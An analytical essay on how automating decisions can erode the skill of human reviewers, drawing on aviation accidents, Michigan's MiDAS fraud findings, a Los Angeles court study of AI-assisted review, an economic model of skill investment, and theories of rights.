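On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul in good visibility hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, describes the sequence of events in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*.

The crew had let the plane get too high during the approach. To bring it down faster, the pilot who was flying chose an autopilot mode that made it start to climb instead, because the plane was below the altitude set in the system. The pilot then switched off the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle. That put the autothrottle, which normally controls speed by adjusting engine power, into a mode where it no longer did. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the mode change.

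At 500 feet, the plane had just slowed to the correct 137 knots, but its engines were still idling and it was sinking much too fast. Under Asiana's procedures, the crew should have abandoned the landing. They realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the plane was no longer able to.

Part of this was confusion about the automation. The pilot had unintentionally switched off automatic speed control (the autothrottle), and the NTSB partly blamed Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for describing these systems inadequately. Its acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew had relied on automated systems "without fully understanding how they interacted" (AIN, 2014). More hours of hand flying would not have taught them how the autothrottle's modes worked.

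The crew also mismanaged a descent in clear weather and failed to watch their speed. But the NTSB found that the pilot had too little training in visual approaches, so the pilot may never have fully learned the skill. It also named fatigue as a contributing factor. According to Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214*, the NTSB ruled out the pilots' certification and qualification as factors, so three qualified people all missed the problem. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to Asiana, the NTSB still asked for more manual flying, both in training and on ordinary flights.

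People also often cite the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example of skill decay. After ice cut off the plane's airspeed readings over the Atlantic, the automation handed control to the crew, and the plane stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people aboard. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* calls skill degradation a key factor, but the line it quotes from the official report is about "the absence of any training" in manual handling at high altitude. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* also says that neither copilot had trained to fly the jet by hand at that height. Because the copilots had never been taught this skill, the crash is better evidence of a failure to acquire skill than of skill decay.

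### What the regulator knew

In January 2013, six months before the Asiana crash, the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. Three years later, the Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA had never found out whether airlines had done so. The agency had no way to determine how often pilots flew manually and no industry-wide data to support its 90% estimate.

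The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines. Only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand flying under normal conditions. One of these told its pilots to hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said the pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend on manual flying.

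Formal checks didn't reliably test manual flying. A pilot who conducts evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a check, to avoid making mistakes. An agency that tested its reviewers with the decision system switched on would have the same problem.

The Inspector General's office asked the FAA to develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough opportunity to maintain their manual skills. The FAA agreed and pointed to a training rule it had issued in 2013. The auditors replied that the FAA hadn't explained how it knew the extra training would be enough, and they left the recommendation open.

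That rule gave airlines until 2019 to train pilots in tasks such as manually flown arrivals and departures, recovery from stalls and loss of reliable airspeed readings. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, reports that a further alert in 2017 recommended letting pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as was safe and practical. Training to prevent and recover from dangerous loss of control has been compulsory since 2019. But Leonidov, who works for the airline VietJet Air, writes that the rules still don't require regular manual practice between annual checks, and that those checks don't consistently assess manual flying separately from managing the automation.

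By the end of 2025 the FAA had made more manual training compulsory, but it still mostly relied on encouraging pilots to fly manually on ordinary flights. Even so, other professions look to aviation as a model. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, for instance, cites the FAA's alerts and urges surgeons to maintain and periodically test their ability to work without AI. The FAA's record suggests that it is much harder to find out whether people follow such advice than to issue it.

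### How far the comparison goes

Flying became safer as automation spread. The Inspector General's office says automation has contributed significantly to safety, and Hart made the same point while presenting the findings on the Asiana crash. Passengers can therefore become safer even as pilots lose skill, if automation prevents more accidents than the lost skill causes. Similarly, an automated benefits system could make fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced, even as those officials became worse at catching the mistakes it still made.

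Pilots also fly at least a little by hand on every trip, because FAA rules generally bar them from using the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off. Officials whose agency automates every first decision don't get even that much practice.

Pilots also get warnings that reviewers don't. In the NASA simulator, an alarm went off when pilots strayed 300 feet from their altitude, and the control column shook before a stall. When planes crash, investigators spend months working out why. If a reviewer wrongly confirms a refusal, probably nobody investigates. A reviewer's skill is also harder to measure than a pilot's, because a landing approach has a correct path, while there is often no agreed answer to how far an illness limits someone's work.

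Reviewers have more time than pilots or Bainbridge's plant operators. Of the 16 pilots whose altimeter lagged, 12 strayed from their altitude but 13 identified the fault, so an out-of-practice official would probably miss fewer wrong refusals than the pilots' deviations suggest. But more time might not have helped the seven pilots who never identified the faulty heading indicator.

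## Have officials and judges lost skill where machines took over their cases?

To measure lost skill directly, researchers would have to test officials on a set of files before their agency automated its decisions, then test the same officials without the system some years later. The closest studies did not do this. They concern accountants whose firm withdrew its software, a benefits agency that had to recheck tens of thousands of fraud findings, and a court with too many cases for its reviewers. Only the accountants showed direct signs of lost skill, and they weren't adjudicators. Evidence from child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County doesn't settle the question either, because the screeners never stopped deciding cases themselves.

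### Accountants who had to work without their software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the accounting firm, which is based in Finland and has nearly 1,000 employees. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account, based on 25 interviews with 16 people.

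The software handled depreciation, the part of a machine's cost that a company deducts each year when it spreads that cost over several years. Finnish companies may deduct different amounts in their accounts and their tax returns. Someone has to track the difference, because it builds up from year to year and becomes hard to trace.

An accountant entered each asset's price and a depreciation method, and the program calculated the rest. It also produced a report laid out like the official tax form, reflected changes in the law and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The earlier paper says the firm used the program for more than a decade, but the later one gives the dates as 2008 to 2015, which is seven years.

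In 2015 managers retired the program to put the whole firm on one accounting system. The new system had no equivalent function, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. Some months later, the tax office and the firm's clients began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had been recording the differences between the two kinds of depreciation. The old program had done this automatically, and the accountants hadn't realised it was part of the job. The firm had to bring in consultants from the program's maker to trace the errors and correct the tax reports.

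Two accountants in the same office needed help with the same problem, but for different reasons. One had managed fixed assets by hand before the program arrived and had forgotten how, a case of skill decay. The other had never done the work without the program, so she had never acquired the skill.

Both accountants were still legally responsible for the reports and were supposed to check them, but they came to trust the program so much that they sent its reports to the tax office without further checks. When the tax office asked about an unclear item, one accountant copied the program's suggested answer. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely used that feature. One recalled losing interest in training sessions on changes to tax law because the program would apply the changes anyway.

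The program's accuracy made this worse by removing feedback. When accountants did the work by hand, the tax office often asked about errors and unclear entries. The program eliminated most of those, so the accountants seldom heard from the tax office and had little reason to think about how the figures worked.

The accountants did recover their skills. They studied the tax rules and the old program's manual, looked up old client records in an offline version of the program and tried to work out how it had reached its figures. The firm held workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the program was withdrawn, their skills were clearly improving, according to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues.

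That is encouraging, but the firm could call on the program's makers and had at least one senior manager who knew the work well. A benefits agency whose experienced officers had all retired might have neither.

Nobody tested the accountants' skill, so the evidence is what they and their managers remembered, and the 2018 paper found only three employees who had used both systems. Some of the trouble came from a poor handover. Managers removed a function without understanding what it did, and the employee responsible for keeping colleagues up to date on the rules left soon afterwards. A well-practised accountant would probably have noticed the missing entries, but a less practised one might also have noticed them with a list of everything the old program did.

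Accounting errors also tend to reveal themselves eventually, because two sets of figures that should agree don't. Nothing similar exposes a wrongly confirmed refusal.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer make decisions that could seriously harm people. The agency wanted software to decide as much of the claims process as possible, according to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), Justia's summary of a federal appeal ruling. The resulting Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, opened to claimants in October 2013 (text of the ruling, FindLaw).

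MiDAS used logic trees, which are fixed sequences of questions and consequences. For example, the system made a finding of fraud if a claimant didn't return a questionnaire or gave certain multiple-choice answers. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and trained staff have decided fraud cases since then.

Staff then went back over the fraud findings from those 22 months that nobody had appealed. The final results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

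| Who made the original fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, with a referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, that is about 44,000 reversals. The Associated Press (2017) reported a higher error rate of 93% that January, based on the first 22,427 cases the state reviewed. Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The agency had been wrong to call them fraudsters and penalise them, but it still held that it had overpaid them.

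Investigators may have helped lower the error rate, but it's unclear whether they cut it in half, because the agency didn't choose at random which cases they saw, and those cases may have differed from the start. Investigators had also been involved in thousands of findings that the agency later reversed.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's earlier announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain why. It covers 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement, of which the agency had reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. A man might earn $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lose his job and claim benefits. Averaging would make it look as though he earned about $460 every week, including the weeks when he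 said he had no work.

The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averages. Even a highly skilled investigator who followed the agency's method would have made the same mistake, so most of these reversals are evidence of a bad rule. Another 15% depended on information that the agency obtained only by contacting the claimant, and 7.5% on information that arrived after the decision. A more experienced investigator might have called the claimant sooner, but more practice at reading files would not have supplied the missing facts.

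The state was slow to correct its errors. In January 2017, a federal judge ordered it to stop collecting money from the people affected until staff reviewed each case and confirmed the findings. That same week, the governor signed a law banning fraud findings that no person had verified, according to a second Associated Press (2017) report. The agency finished its review in August 2017, two years after it switched off the automatic decisions and nearly four years after MiDAS launched. It was then refunding more than $20.8 million. The state settled a class action for $20 million in autumn 2022, according to Bridge Michigan.

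Claimants had been able to appeal all along, but appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total. However skilled the appeal judges were, they couldn't help people who didn't appeal. In the year to September 2016, the judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency decisions they reviewed, including those that didn't involve fraud, often after hearing facts that the agency hadn't had.

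### Losing staff and losing skill

Michigan is a strong example of what can happen when a computer decides cases without a person checking, but it doesn't show that the state's examiners became worse at their jobs. In its announcements about the review, the agency did not report how many examiners it had before and after MiDAS or how accurately they decided cases by hand.

An agency can lose reviewers without the remaining ones losing skill. Suppose an agency has 10,000 files to review each year and 50 officers, who can each review 200 properly and recognise 90% of the wrong refusals they see. If it dismisses 40 officers, the remaining ten can review only 2,000 files. If they choose those files at random, they will find 18% of all the wrong refusals. If the agency instead keeps all 50 but their skill falls until they recognise only 30% of the wrong refusals they see, they will find 30% of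 the total, because they can still review every file.

In this example, the dismissals do more damage than the loss of skill, but they may be easier to reverse. The agency can hire experienced officers as long as other agencies still train them. An agency whose officers have lost their skill has to retrain them, and it may not notice that it needs to. Dismissals can also lead to a loss of skill, because ten overworked reviewers have little time to teach anyone new.

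Michigan still found people who could recheck 62,784 cases, mostly in 2016 and 2017, which is some evidence against a collapse in skill. But 22 months is a short time for experienced examiners to forget their work. Many of the reversals also followed from a change in the evidence rules, and nobody seems to have measured how accurate the second review was.

### Do judges learn from their caseload?

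Iverson and colleagues found that corporate cases in American bankruptcy courts took longer under new judges than under experienced ones. These courts assign corporate cases to judges at random, so new judges shouldn't get systematically harder ones. New judges usually have years of legal practice, so if they still get better on the bench, deciding cases must teach them something their earlier career didn't.

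This supports the idea that adjudicators learn on the job, but it measures how efficiently a judge handles a case, and a quick decision can still be wrong. Corporate bankruptcies are also long and complicated, and the judge sees over the following months how earlier rulings turned out, whereas officials who decide benefits claims seldom see the results of their decisions. The result is compatible with the poor record of court judges in the review that Kahneman and Klein cited, if judges improve more at managing cases than at predicting what people will do.

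The bankruptcy result is also about skill that judges gain, so it doesn't show how much skill an experienced judge would lose after several years without ordinary cases.

### Law students and a busy court

Debt cases in Los Angeles allow a rough comparison between inexperienced reviewers and a working court. When a defendant doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, the court can give the creditor a default judgment. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so the court's check may be the only chance to catch a mistake in the creditor's papers.

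The court receives as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. Its research attorneys have to check each one against more than a dozen legal requirements, and they spend about four minutes on it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy up old debts. They found that 4% had defects that should have ruled out a judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In 10% the court should have awarded less, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment was granted.

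The audit included 92 cases that the researchers sampled from requests for judgment. Six had disqualifying defects, but the court hadn't rejected any of the 92.

The researchers then recruited 66 law students, gave them 80 minutes of training and asked each to review 12 cases. Half of the experiment's 408 reviews came from students working alone and half from students with an AI assistant. The assistant recommended an answer on whether each requirement was met and quoted the passages in the file that supported it.

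| | Students alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected cases with a disqualifying defect | 73% | 82% |
| Accepted cases without one | 82% | 91% |
| Spotted requests for too much money | 61% | 94% |
| Accepted requests for a proper amount | 93% | 91% |

Only 11 of the 204 reviews by students working alone involved a disqualifying defect. The students rejected about 8 of those, while the court had rejected none of the cases with such defects, but they also mistakenly rejected about 35 of the other 193. They were therefore right on this question in 81% of reviews, whereas someone who approved every case without reading it would have been right in 95%.

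A reviewer who approves every case can score high on accuracy while catching none of the errors that review is meant to catch. A high score doesn't make blanket approval a good policy, because a mistaken approval can cost someone part of their wages, while a mistaken rejection makes a debt buyer put more work into a sound case.

The students also had advantages over the court's staff. They worked from a checklist and printed reference materials and had up to ten minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues point out that the checklist alone may have improved the students' accuracy. The court's attorneys might have done as well or better under the same conditions, but nobody tested this. People had reviewed the court's cases by hand, so automation can't have caused its mistakes.

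For this kind of work, a checklist and enough time may make up for much of the missing experience. The defects were mostly things a careful reader could find in the documents, like the loan agreement that would prove the benefit claimant's case. The 35 mistaken rejections suggest that the students may have been unfamiliar with how an acceptable file looks. They could learn that from ordinary cases, although the study can't confirm it without experienced reviewers for comparison.

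Students with the assistant made only about 17 mistaken rejections and spent 26% less time on each requirement. The assistant, which used an older model, GPT-4.1, was more accurate by itself than unaided students on all seven requirements. Students using it caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

The whole session lasted four hours, so it can't show how reviewers would change after months with the assistant. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court. If the court's attorneys reviewed comparable cases without the assistant at the start and end of that year, the study could provide the before-and-after test missing from the evidence on adjudicators.

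### If AI decided the small cases

In the Los Angeles experiment, a person still looked at every case. In a tiered system, AI would decide minor cases and human judges would hear appeals, which is close to what a right to human review provides. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, cites a reported Estonian project for claims of up to €7,000 as an example of such a system, but Estonia's justice ministry has since denied that it was developing an AI judge.

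Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, mentions tiered systems only briefly, but her warnings apply to any mixture of human and AI judging. She first warns that judges who trust the AI too much will lose skill, which she calls "skill fade". Her evidence is an article by Casner about pilots, so her claim about judges is a prediction extrapolated from aviation.

She also thinks it is hard to keep judges alert. People learn when to trust a machine by watching it succeed and fail. A court would therefore want its system to fail often enough to keep the judges engaged, but every failure could harm someone whose case is before the court.

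Crootof's main concern is that the law itself would stop developing. In common law systems such as the American one, judges change the law gradually through many decisions, most of them minor. A program applies the rules as its designers wrote them, and its code may be as hard to change as a statute. People who work with the program for years may come to see its way of deciding as the natural one. If judging also starts to look like a routine application of rules, the job may attract different people. Crootof expects these changes, together with skill fade, to make judges less likely to question the AI even when it is clearly wrong.

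A tiered system would worsen several of these problems, because judges who saw only appeals would have trouble noticing that a rule had started producing unfair results in cases nobody appealed.

Small cases can involve more judgement than they seem to. Crootof describes an experiment in which groups of programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits in New York. Some groups were told to follow the letter of the law and others its intent. For the same driving, the first set of programs issued an average of 498 tickets and the second an average of 1.5. The programmers had to decide whether to ignore small excesses and whether a long stretch of speeding was one offence or many. Police officers make those choices on the road and can choose differently each time.

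The strongest reply is that courts don't have enough people to give every small case this kind of attention. Tim Wu, a law professor whose work Crootof was responding to, told the Los Angeles Review of Books that there are too many disputes for human judges to decide them all in a reasoned way. The legal system already uses shortcuts such as plea agreements and private arbitration. Wu doesn't want machines to replace judges entirely, but he thinks courts will probably start to rely on software for large volumes of disputes.

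The Los Angeles audit makes this reply more convincing. A reviewer who has four minutes per case and hardly ever rejects one probably learns little about recognising bad cases. If AI took over that work and the court used the saved time to review doubtful files carefully, its reviewers might become more skilled. Crootof herself accepts that AI assistance could free judges to be more thoughtful, and that a court, unlike an aircraft, can pause while someone sorts out a problem.

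But Wu's point about scarce attention is about getting through today's cases, and it doesn't explain how the next generation of appeal judges would learn. Most of today's appeal judges practised law for years first, but legal practice is changing too. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in the year to 2025. If junior lawyers do less of the ordinary work themselves, courts can't assume that new judges will have the same experience as before.

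The reply is therefore most persuasive where people already decide cases in a hurry and the disputes depend on documents. It is much weaker where officials or judges think carefully about ordinary cases, because automation would then take away useful practice.

### How far courts use AI now

Most known uses of AI in American courts are to assist people. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, cites a recent survey in which more than 60% of 112 responding federal judges used at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research. The figures don't show how many cases AI affected or how much the judges relied on it. The judges who responded may also have been more interested in AI than those who didn't.

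The New York court system's AI policy, which covers all its judges and employees, treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing because they may invent citations or produce incorrect analysis. The court's technology division decides which tools staff may use, but its approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, not that it is good at any particular legal task. Under separate recommendations from the court system's advisory committee, judges may delegate drafting to AI but must make the decision themselves.

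AI also reaches courts through the papers people file. In a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-written rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, but a rise that large probably reflects a real change. Judges may therefore be reading AI-written arguments even if they never use AI themselves.

None of this takes whole cases away from judges, unlike MiDAS, which took fraud findings away from Michigan's staff. But judges and their clerks get practice from doing research and drafting, as much as the junior lawyers Cline worries about do.

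Williams explains that that practice could matter for review because an omitted case is harder to catch than an invented one. Anyone can look up an invented case and find that it doesn't exist. But if an AI leaves out a real case that should have decided the matter, nothing in its draft shows the gap, and a reviewer can find it only by doing the research again. A New York judge has called such omissions a major problem in AI-generated filings, which sometimes ignore appeals court rulings that the judge must follow.

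## Why would reviewers' skill be allowed to run down while the right stays in law?

In a hypothetical agency, 200 officials each decide 500 benefit claims a year, or 100,000 in total. An AI system takes over the first decisions and claimants contest 1% of them, which makes 1,000 reviews a year. If all 200 officials share the reviews, each does five. Two full-time reviewers could do all 1,000 at the old pace, so the agency keeps two and finds other jobs for the rest.

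This works for several years. Then an auditor discovers that the system has been misreading bank transfers, and 20,000 past decisions turn out to be faulty. If redoing a claim takes as long as deciding it once did, the two reviewers would need 20 years, even without taking any new disputes. The old staff would have finished in about ten weeks. A real agency, Michigan's, faced work on this scale when it rechecked its fraud findings.

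The agency lost individual practice, a normal mix of cases and reserve capacity, though it could have kept one without the others. Its two reviewers get as much practice as ever, but they see only disputes and can't clear a large backlog. Keeping all 200 officials on reviews would have preserved the reserve but left each with about two and a half days' casework a year. Adding some uncontested claims to the two reviewers' work would give them a more normal mix but wouldn't restore the reserve.

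The agency would need 40 extra reviewers to clear the backlog within a year. In most years there is no such backlog, and a manager would have to justify paying them for an emergency that hadn't happened. An agency can therefore run down its reserve of reviewers without anyone acting in bad faith.

### Why a better system makes skill look like a poor investment

Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of this kind of choice, in which an organisation uses people and an automated checker together to find errors, and the checker sometimes stops working. In each period, the organisation decides how much to do to maintain its people's skill, either by leaving them some routine work as practice or by training them. They lose 15% of their skill each period unless practice or training replaces it. The organisation bears the full harm of every missed error and knows that skill fades and the checker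 will sometimes fail, so it isn't being careless when it makes this decision.

Evidence of an error can come from basic information that anyone could use, from people's skill and from the checker. Gan and Gan add these together. With the numbers they chose, the chance of catching an error is

Φ(√(0.25 + K + C) − 1.645)

where K is people's skill, C is what the checker contributes and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. The 0.25 is the basic evidence, and the 1.645 means that people may wrongly raise the alarm on 5% of sound cases.

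Extra evidence helps less when there is already a lot of it. Suppose the staff have two units of skill. A third unit would raise the share of errors they catch from 44% to 56% with no checker, and from 68% to 76% with the weakest checker in the model. With the strongest checker, they already catch 99.6%, and a third unit adds about a tenth of a percentage point. An organisation that buys a better checker therefore gets less benefit from spending on skill while the checker works, so it spends less on it.

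It gives up practice before training, because the first units of training are cheaper. Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is, and then made the checker fail after a long period of working well:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
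| Less informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Gan and Gan simulated these results using inputs chosen for illustration, not estimated from a real organisation. When the best checker first fails, the staff catch only slightly more than the 12.6% of errors that people with no training in the task would catch. The organisation starts rebuilding skill at once, and most of the gap closes within ten periods.

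Over a long simulated history that includes the failures, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest checker, 8.8% compared with 15.0%. During the failures alone, it misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%.

A claimant who asks for a review is in a similar position to someone whose case comes up when the system fails, because her reviewer has to judge the claim without relying on the system's answer. A more accurate system could therefore leave her with a less skilled reviewer, while the agency's managers see fewer errors overall and no reason to spend more on reviewers.

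They would also have the least reason to spend when everything was going well. In the model, failures are uncommon but last about eight periods on average. With the intermediate checker, the first unit of skill is worth more than twice as much to the organisation during a failure as it is when the checker is working. But the organisation has to build its reserve before the failure starts.

#### When someone else bears the harm

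A benefits agency also has less incentive to maintain reviewers' skill than the organisation in the model, because it doesn't bear the full harm of its mistakes. If it wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant goes without the money and the agency keeps it unless someone overturns the decision. Gan and Gan modelled an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from missed errors. With the intermediate checker, that organisation caught 23% of errors when the checker first failed, compared with 50% for one that bears all the harm. An organisation that bore less than 3.4% of the harm would never spend anything on skill.

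Making agencies pay for their mistakes would help, but the organisation that caught only 21.5% already bore all the harm. It minimised its total expected costs, and nobody required it to meet any particular standard during a failure.

Such a standard might be affordable. Gan and Gan calculated the cost of always keeping enough skill to catch at least half of errors without the checker. For the organisation with the best checker, this raised costs by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period in the model's units. The organisation with the intermediate checker already met the standard at a cost of 1.203. In this example, an organisation that upgraded from the intermediate checker to the best one could meet the standard and still save money.

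### When the result fails

The model doesn't fit the invented agency exactly. In the model, people work alongside the checker and their skill adds to its evidence, but the agency's AI decides claims alone and people see only the disputes. Gan and Gan point out that if people mattered only when the checker failed, a better checker would not by itself make their expertise less valuable.

The agency could still let reviewers' skill run down for a simpler reason. If a better system halves the number of wrong refusals, a skilled reviewer will probably correct about half as many each year for the same salary. The agency then gets less from paying for skill, though skill matters just as much to each person who is wrongly refused.

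The result also depends on people and the checker being substitutes. Some tools make experts more useful, for example by flagging an odd pattern of payments that only an experienced official can interpret. Even within the model, people's skill and the checker can reinforce each other if the organisation tolerates false alarms on fewer than about 2.3% of sound cases, but only where the two together catch fewer than half of errors. This therefore doesn't apply to a checker that is already good. Cheap and effective training could also keep skill high however good the checker became.

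Gan and Gan also assume that the organisation knows when its checker has failed, so in their simulation it starts rebuilding skill immediately. But a benefits system can misread a loan as wages without the agency noticing, and Michigan's automatic fraud findings went on for 22 months. An agency unaware of the problem has no reason to start retraining, so its recovery could be much slower than the simulated one.

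An organisation can also respond to a failure without more skill, by delaying decisions, suspending the service or accepting more false alarms. If the organisation with the best checker accepts false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, it catches 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5% when the checker first fails. A benefits agency could similarly tell reviewers to decide in the claimant's favour when they are unsure. It would pay some people who don't qualify, but this might protect claimants better than an inexperienced reviewer's best guess.

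The colonoscopy and aviation studies are compatible with the model, but Gan and Gan accept that none isolates the model's mechanism. Nobody has shown that a real organisation let its reviewers' skill fade because its automated system had improved. The model shows that a careful organisation could do this, which is a reason not to rely on good management alone to prevent it.

### Why retraining can come too late

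An agency might plan to retrain people when it needs them, but retraining takes time. Gan and Gan work out how much skill an organisation must already have to manage until retraining is finished.

Suppose a review body needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and can't benefit from new training until four periods after a failure begins. It has to rely on its existing skill in the period when the failure starts and the three after that. If it starts at 1, its skill falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, so it meets the requirement only in the first period. To still have 1 in the fourth period, it must start with 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.372, about 37% more than the required level.

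In symbols, the condition is

K ≥ K* / q^(L−1)

where K is the skill available when the failure begins, K* is the skill required, q is the share that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training counts.

The same arithmetic applies to staff who leave. Suppose the invented agency wants always to have at least 40 competent reviewers, but it has stopped recruiting. A tenth of its reviewers leave each year, and a recruit needs four years to become competent. Even if it resumes recruiting now, the agency needs 55 reviewers today, because that number will fall to about 50, then 45, then 40 before the new recruits are ready. If it already had trainees, with four qualifying each year, 40 reviewers would be enough.

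The 10% loss and the four-period delay are only examples. The reserve can be smaller if the failure ends early, if experienced help arrives from elsewhere or if the emergency work keeps people in practice, as reviewing 20,000 files probably would. But the calculation holds whatever caused the shortage, so an agency whose reviewers had all retired would face the same delay even if AI had nothing to do with it.

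### Why an individual right doesn't protect the pool

Suppose the agency automates in stages, beginning with simple renewals and ending with disability claims. At each stage, the remaining officials can handle every request for review and still remember how to decide a claim, so no claimant can say the agency has violated her right. Years later, a woman gets a reviewer who can't recognise a family loan. None of the staffing decisions that led to this was about her, and all of them were made long ago.

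Article 22 of the GDPR may entitle her to human intervention in her own case, but not to insist that the agency keep 40 officials practised at reviewing cases.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's definition of a right offers one way to understand the gap. In *The Nature of Rights* (1988), he says a person has a right when, other things being equal, some aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason for holding someone else to be under a duty. The woman's interest in her benefit seems a good enough reason to make the agency look at her file again. But it's much harder to argue that her interest alone justifies paying 40 people for a decade.

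Raz argues that a group can have a collective right to a public good when its members' shared interest is enough to create a duty but no single member's interest is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* gives the example of a city with dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's safety may not be enough to oblige the city to build a network of walkways, but the safety of all its pedestrians may be. Claimants are in much the same position, so they may have a collective moral right to a pool of skilled reviewers.

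That right would be hard to use in practice. Claimants are scattered, and most people who will need a review in ten years don't know it yet. Someone would have to act for them before reviewers' skill disappeared, but a right to contest decisions about oneself doesn't give anyone that role.

#### Could each claimant have a right to the pool?

Clean air is a possible counterexample. Everyone in a town shares it, and providing it may take collective effort, but a factory that pollutes the air arguably violates each resident's own right to clean air. The legal scholar Denise Réaume made this point in 1988. Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, agrees that such goods pose no special problem for individual rights. But he sees a problem with goods that people can enjoy only together, such as a shared culture, because a right to them would oblige other people to value certain things.

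A pool of reviewers is more like clean air than like a culture, because the woman benefits from a skilled reviewer even if nobody else ever asks for one. Unlike air, reviewers' time can be used up by other people, but Marmor notes that a public park can also become crowded. Nothing in the idea of a right would therefore stop a legislature from giving every claimant a right to a properly maintained pool.

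Raz also gives an argument for creating a duty to keep reviewers skilled. He holds that an old right can give rise to new duties when circumstances change. In his example, the right to political participation is old, but modern government is so complex that the right now justifies a duty to publish plans before deciding on them. In the same way, a right to review may have needed no separate duty to keep officials skilled when they decided every claim, but it may need one after automation.

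The cost of the pool also looks less disproportionate if other people's interests count as well as the woman's. In *Rights and Politics*, a later lecture, Raz argues that the weight of a right can depend partly on the common good it serves. A person's right to vote, for instance, gets much of its force from everyone's interest in living in a democracy. Everyone who might receive an automated refusal has an interest in reviews that catch mistakes, which strengthens the case for making the agency pay for skilled reviewers.

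But a good argument for a duty doesn't make it law. Raz thought the right to political participation justified a duty on the British government to publish its plans, yet he accepted that English law imposed no such duty. A parliament or court would have to create it. Similarly, the claimant may have a strong moral case for maintaining a pool of skilled reviewers but no legal duty she can enforce.

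Even if she sued over a poor review and won, the pool of skilled reviewers might not recover. The court could order a new review by someone competent, and the agency could borrow an expert from another office for the afternoon. That would solve her problem at little expense but wouldn't help the next claimant. If no expert was left to borrow, the agency would have to train one before it could carry out the order.

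### Isn't every right like this?

The obvious reply is that all rights depend on institutions, so a right to human review is not unusual in this. The political scientist Stephen Holmes and the law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *The Cost of Rights* (1999) that every legally enforceable right costs money. In a newspaper article that year, *Why We Should Celebrate Paying Taxes*, they wrote that rights "are meaningless unless enforced by government".

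They included even rights that seem to require only that the state leave people alone. A homeowner's property rights depend on police, courts and land registries. *Rights, Costs, and the Incommensurability Problem* (Barnett, 2000), a review of the book, repeats some of its figures, including $203 million for general property and records management in 1997 and at least $1.1 million to put out one large fire on Long Island. If governments stopped paying for such services, property rights would also fail in practice while remaining in law.

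The reply is correct, though limited, and the fire service is a particularly good comparison. Firefighters spend much of their time waiting for emergencies, and the public pays for them to train in the meantime. A government could also pay skilled reviewers to train, so their skill needn't disappear just because people rarely need it.

Agencies have never had to budget separately for reviewers' skill. They paid officials to decide ordinary claims, and officials became capable reviewers by doing that work. Judges who hear trials also stay in practice through work the state already pays them to do. When an agency automates its claims, it stops paying for the casework, so reviewers lose their practice even if nobody intended that. From then on, somebody has to ask for money specifically to keep reviewers skilled.

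Neglect is also easier to see in a fire service than in human review. Neighbours notice when a house burns down because firefighters arrived too late, but voters and the agency's own managers may never learn that a reviewer wrongly confirmed a refusal.

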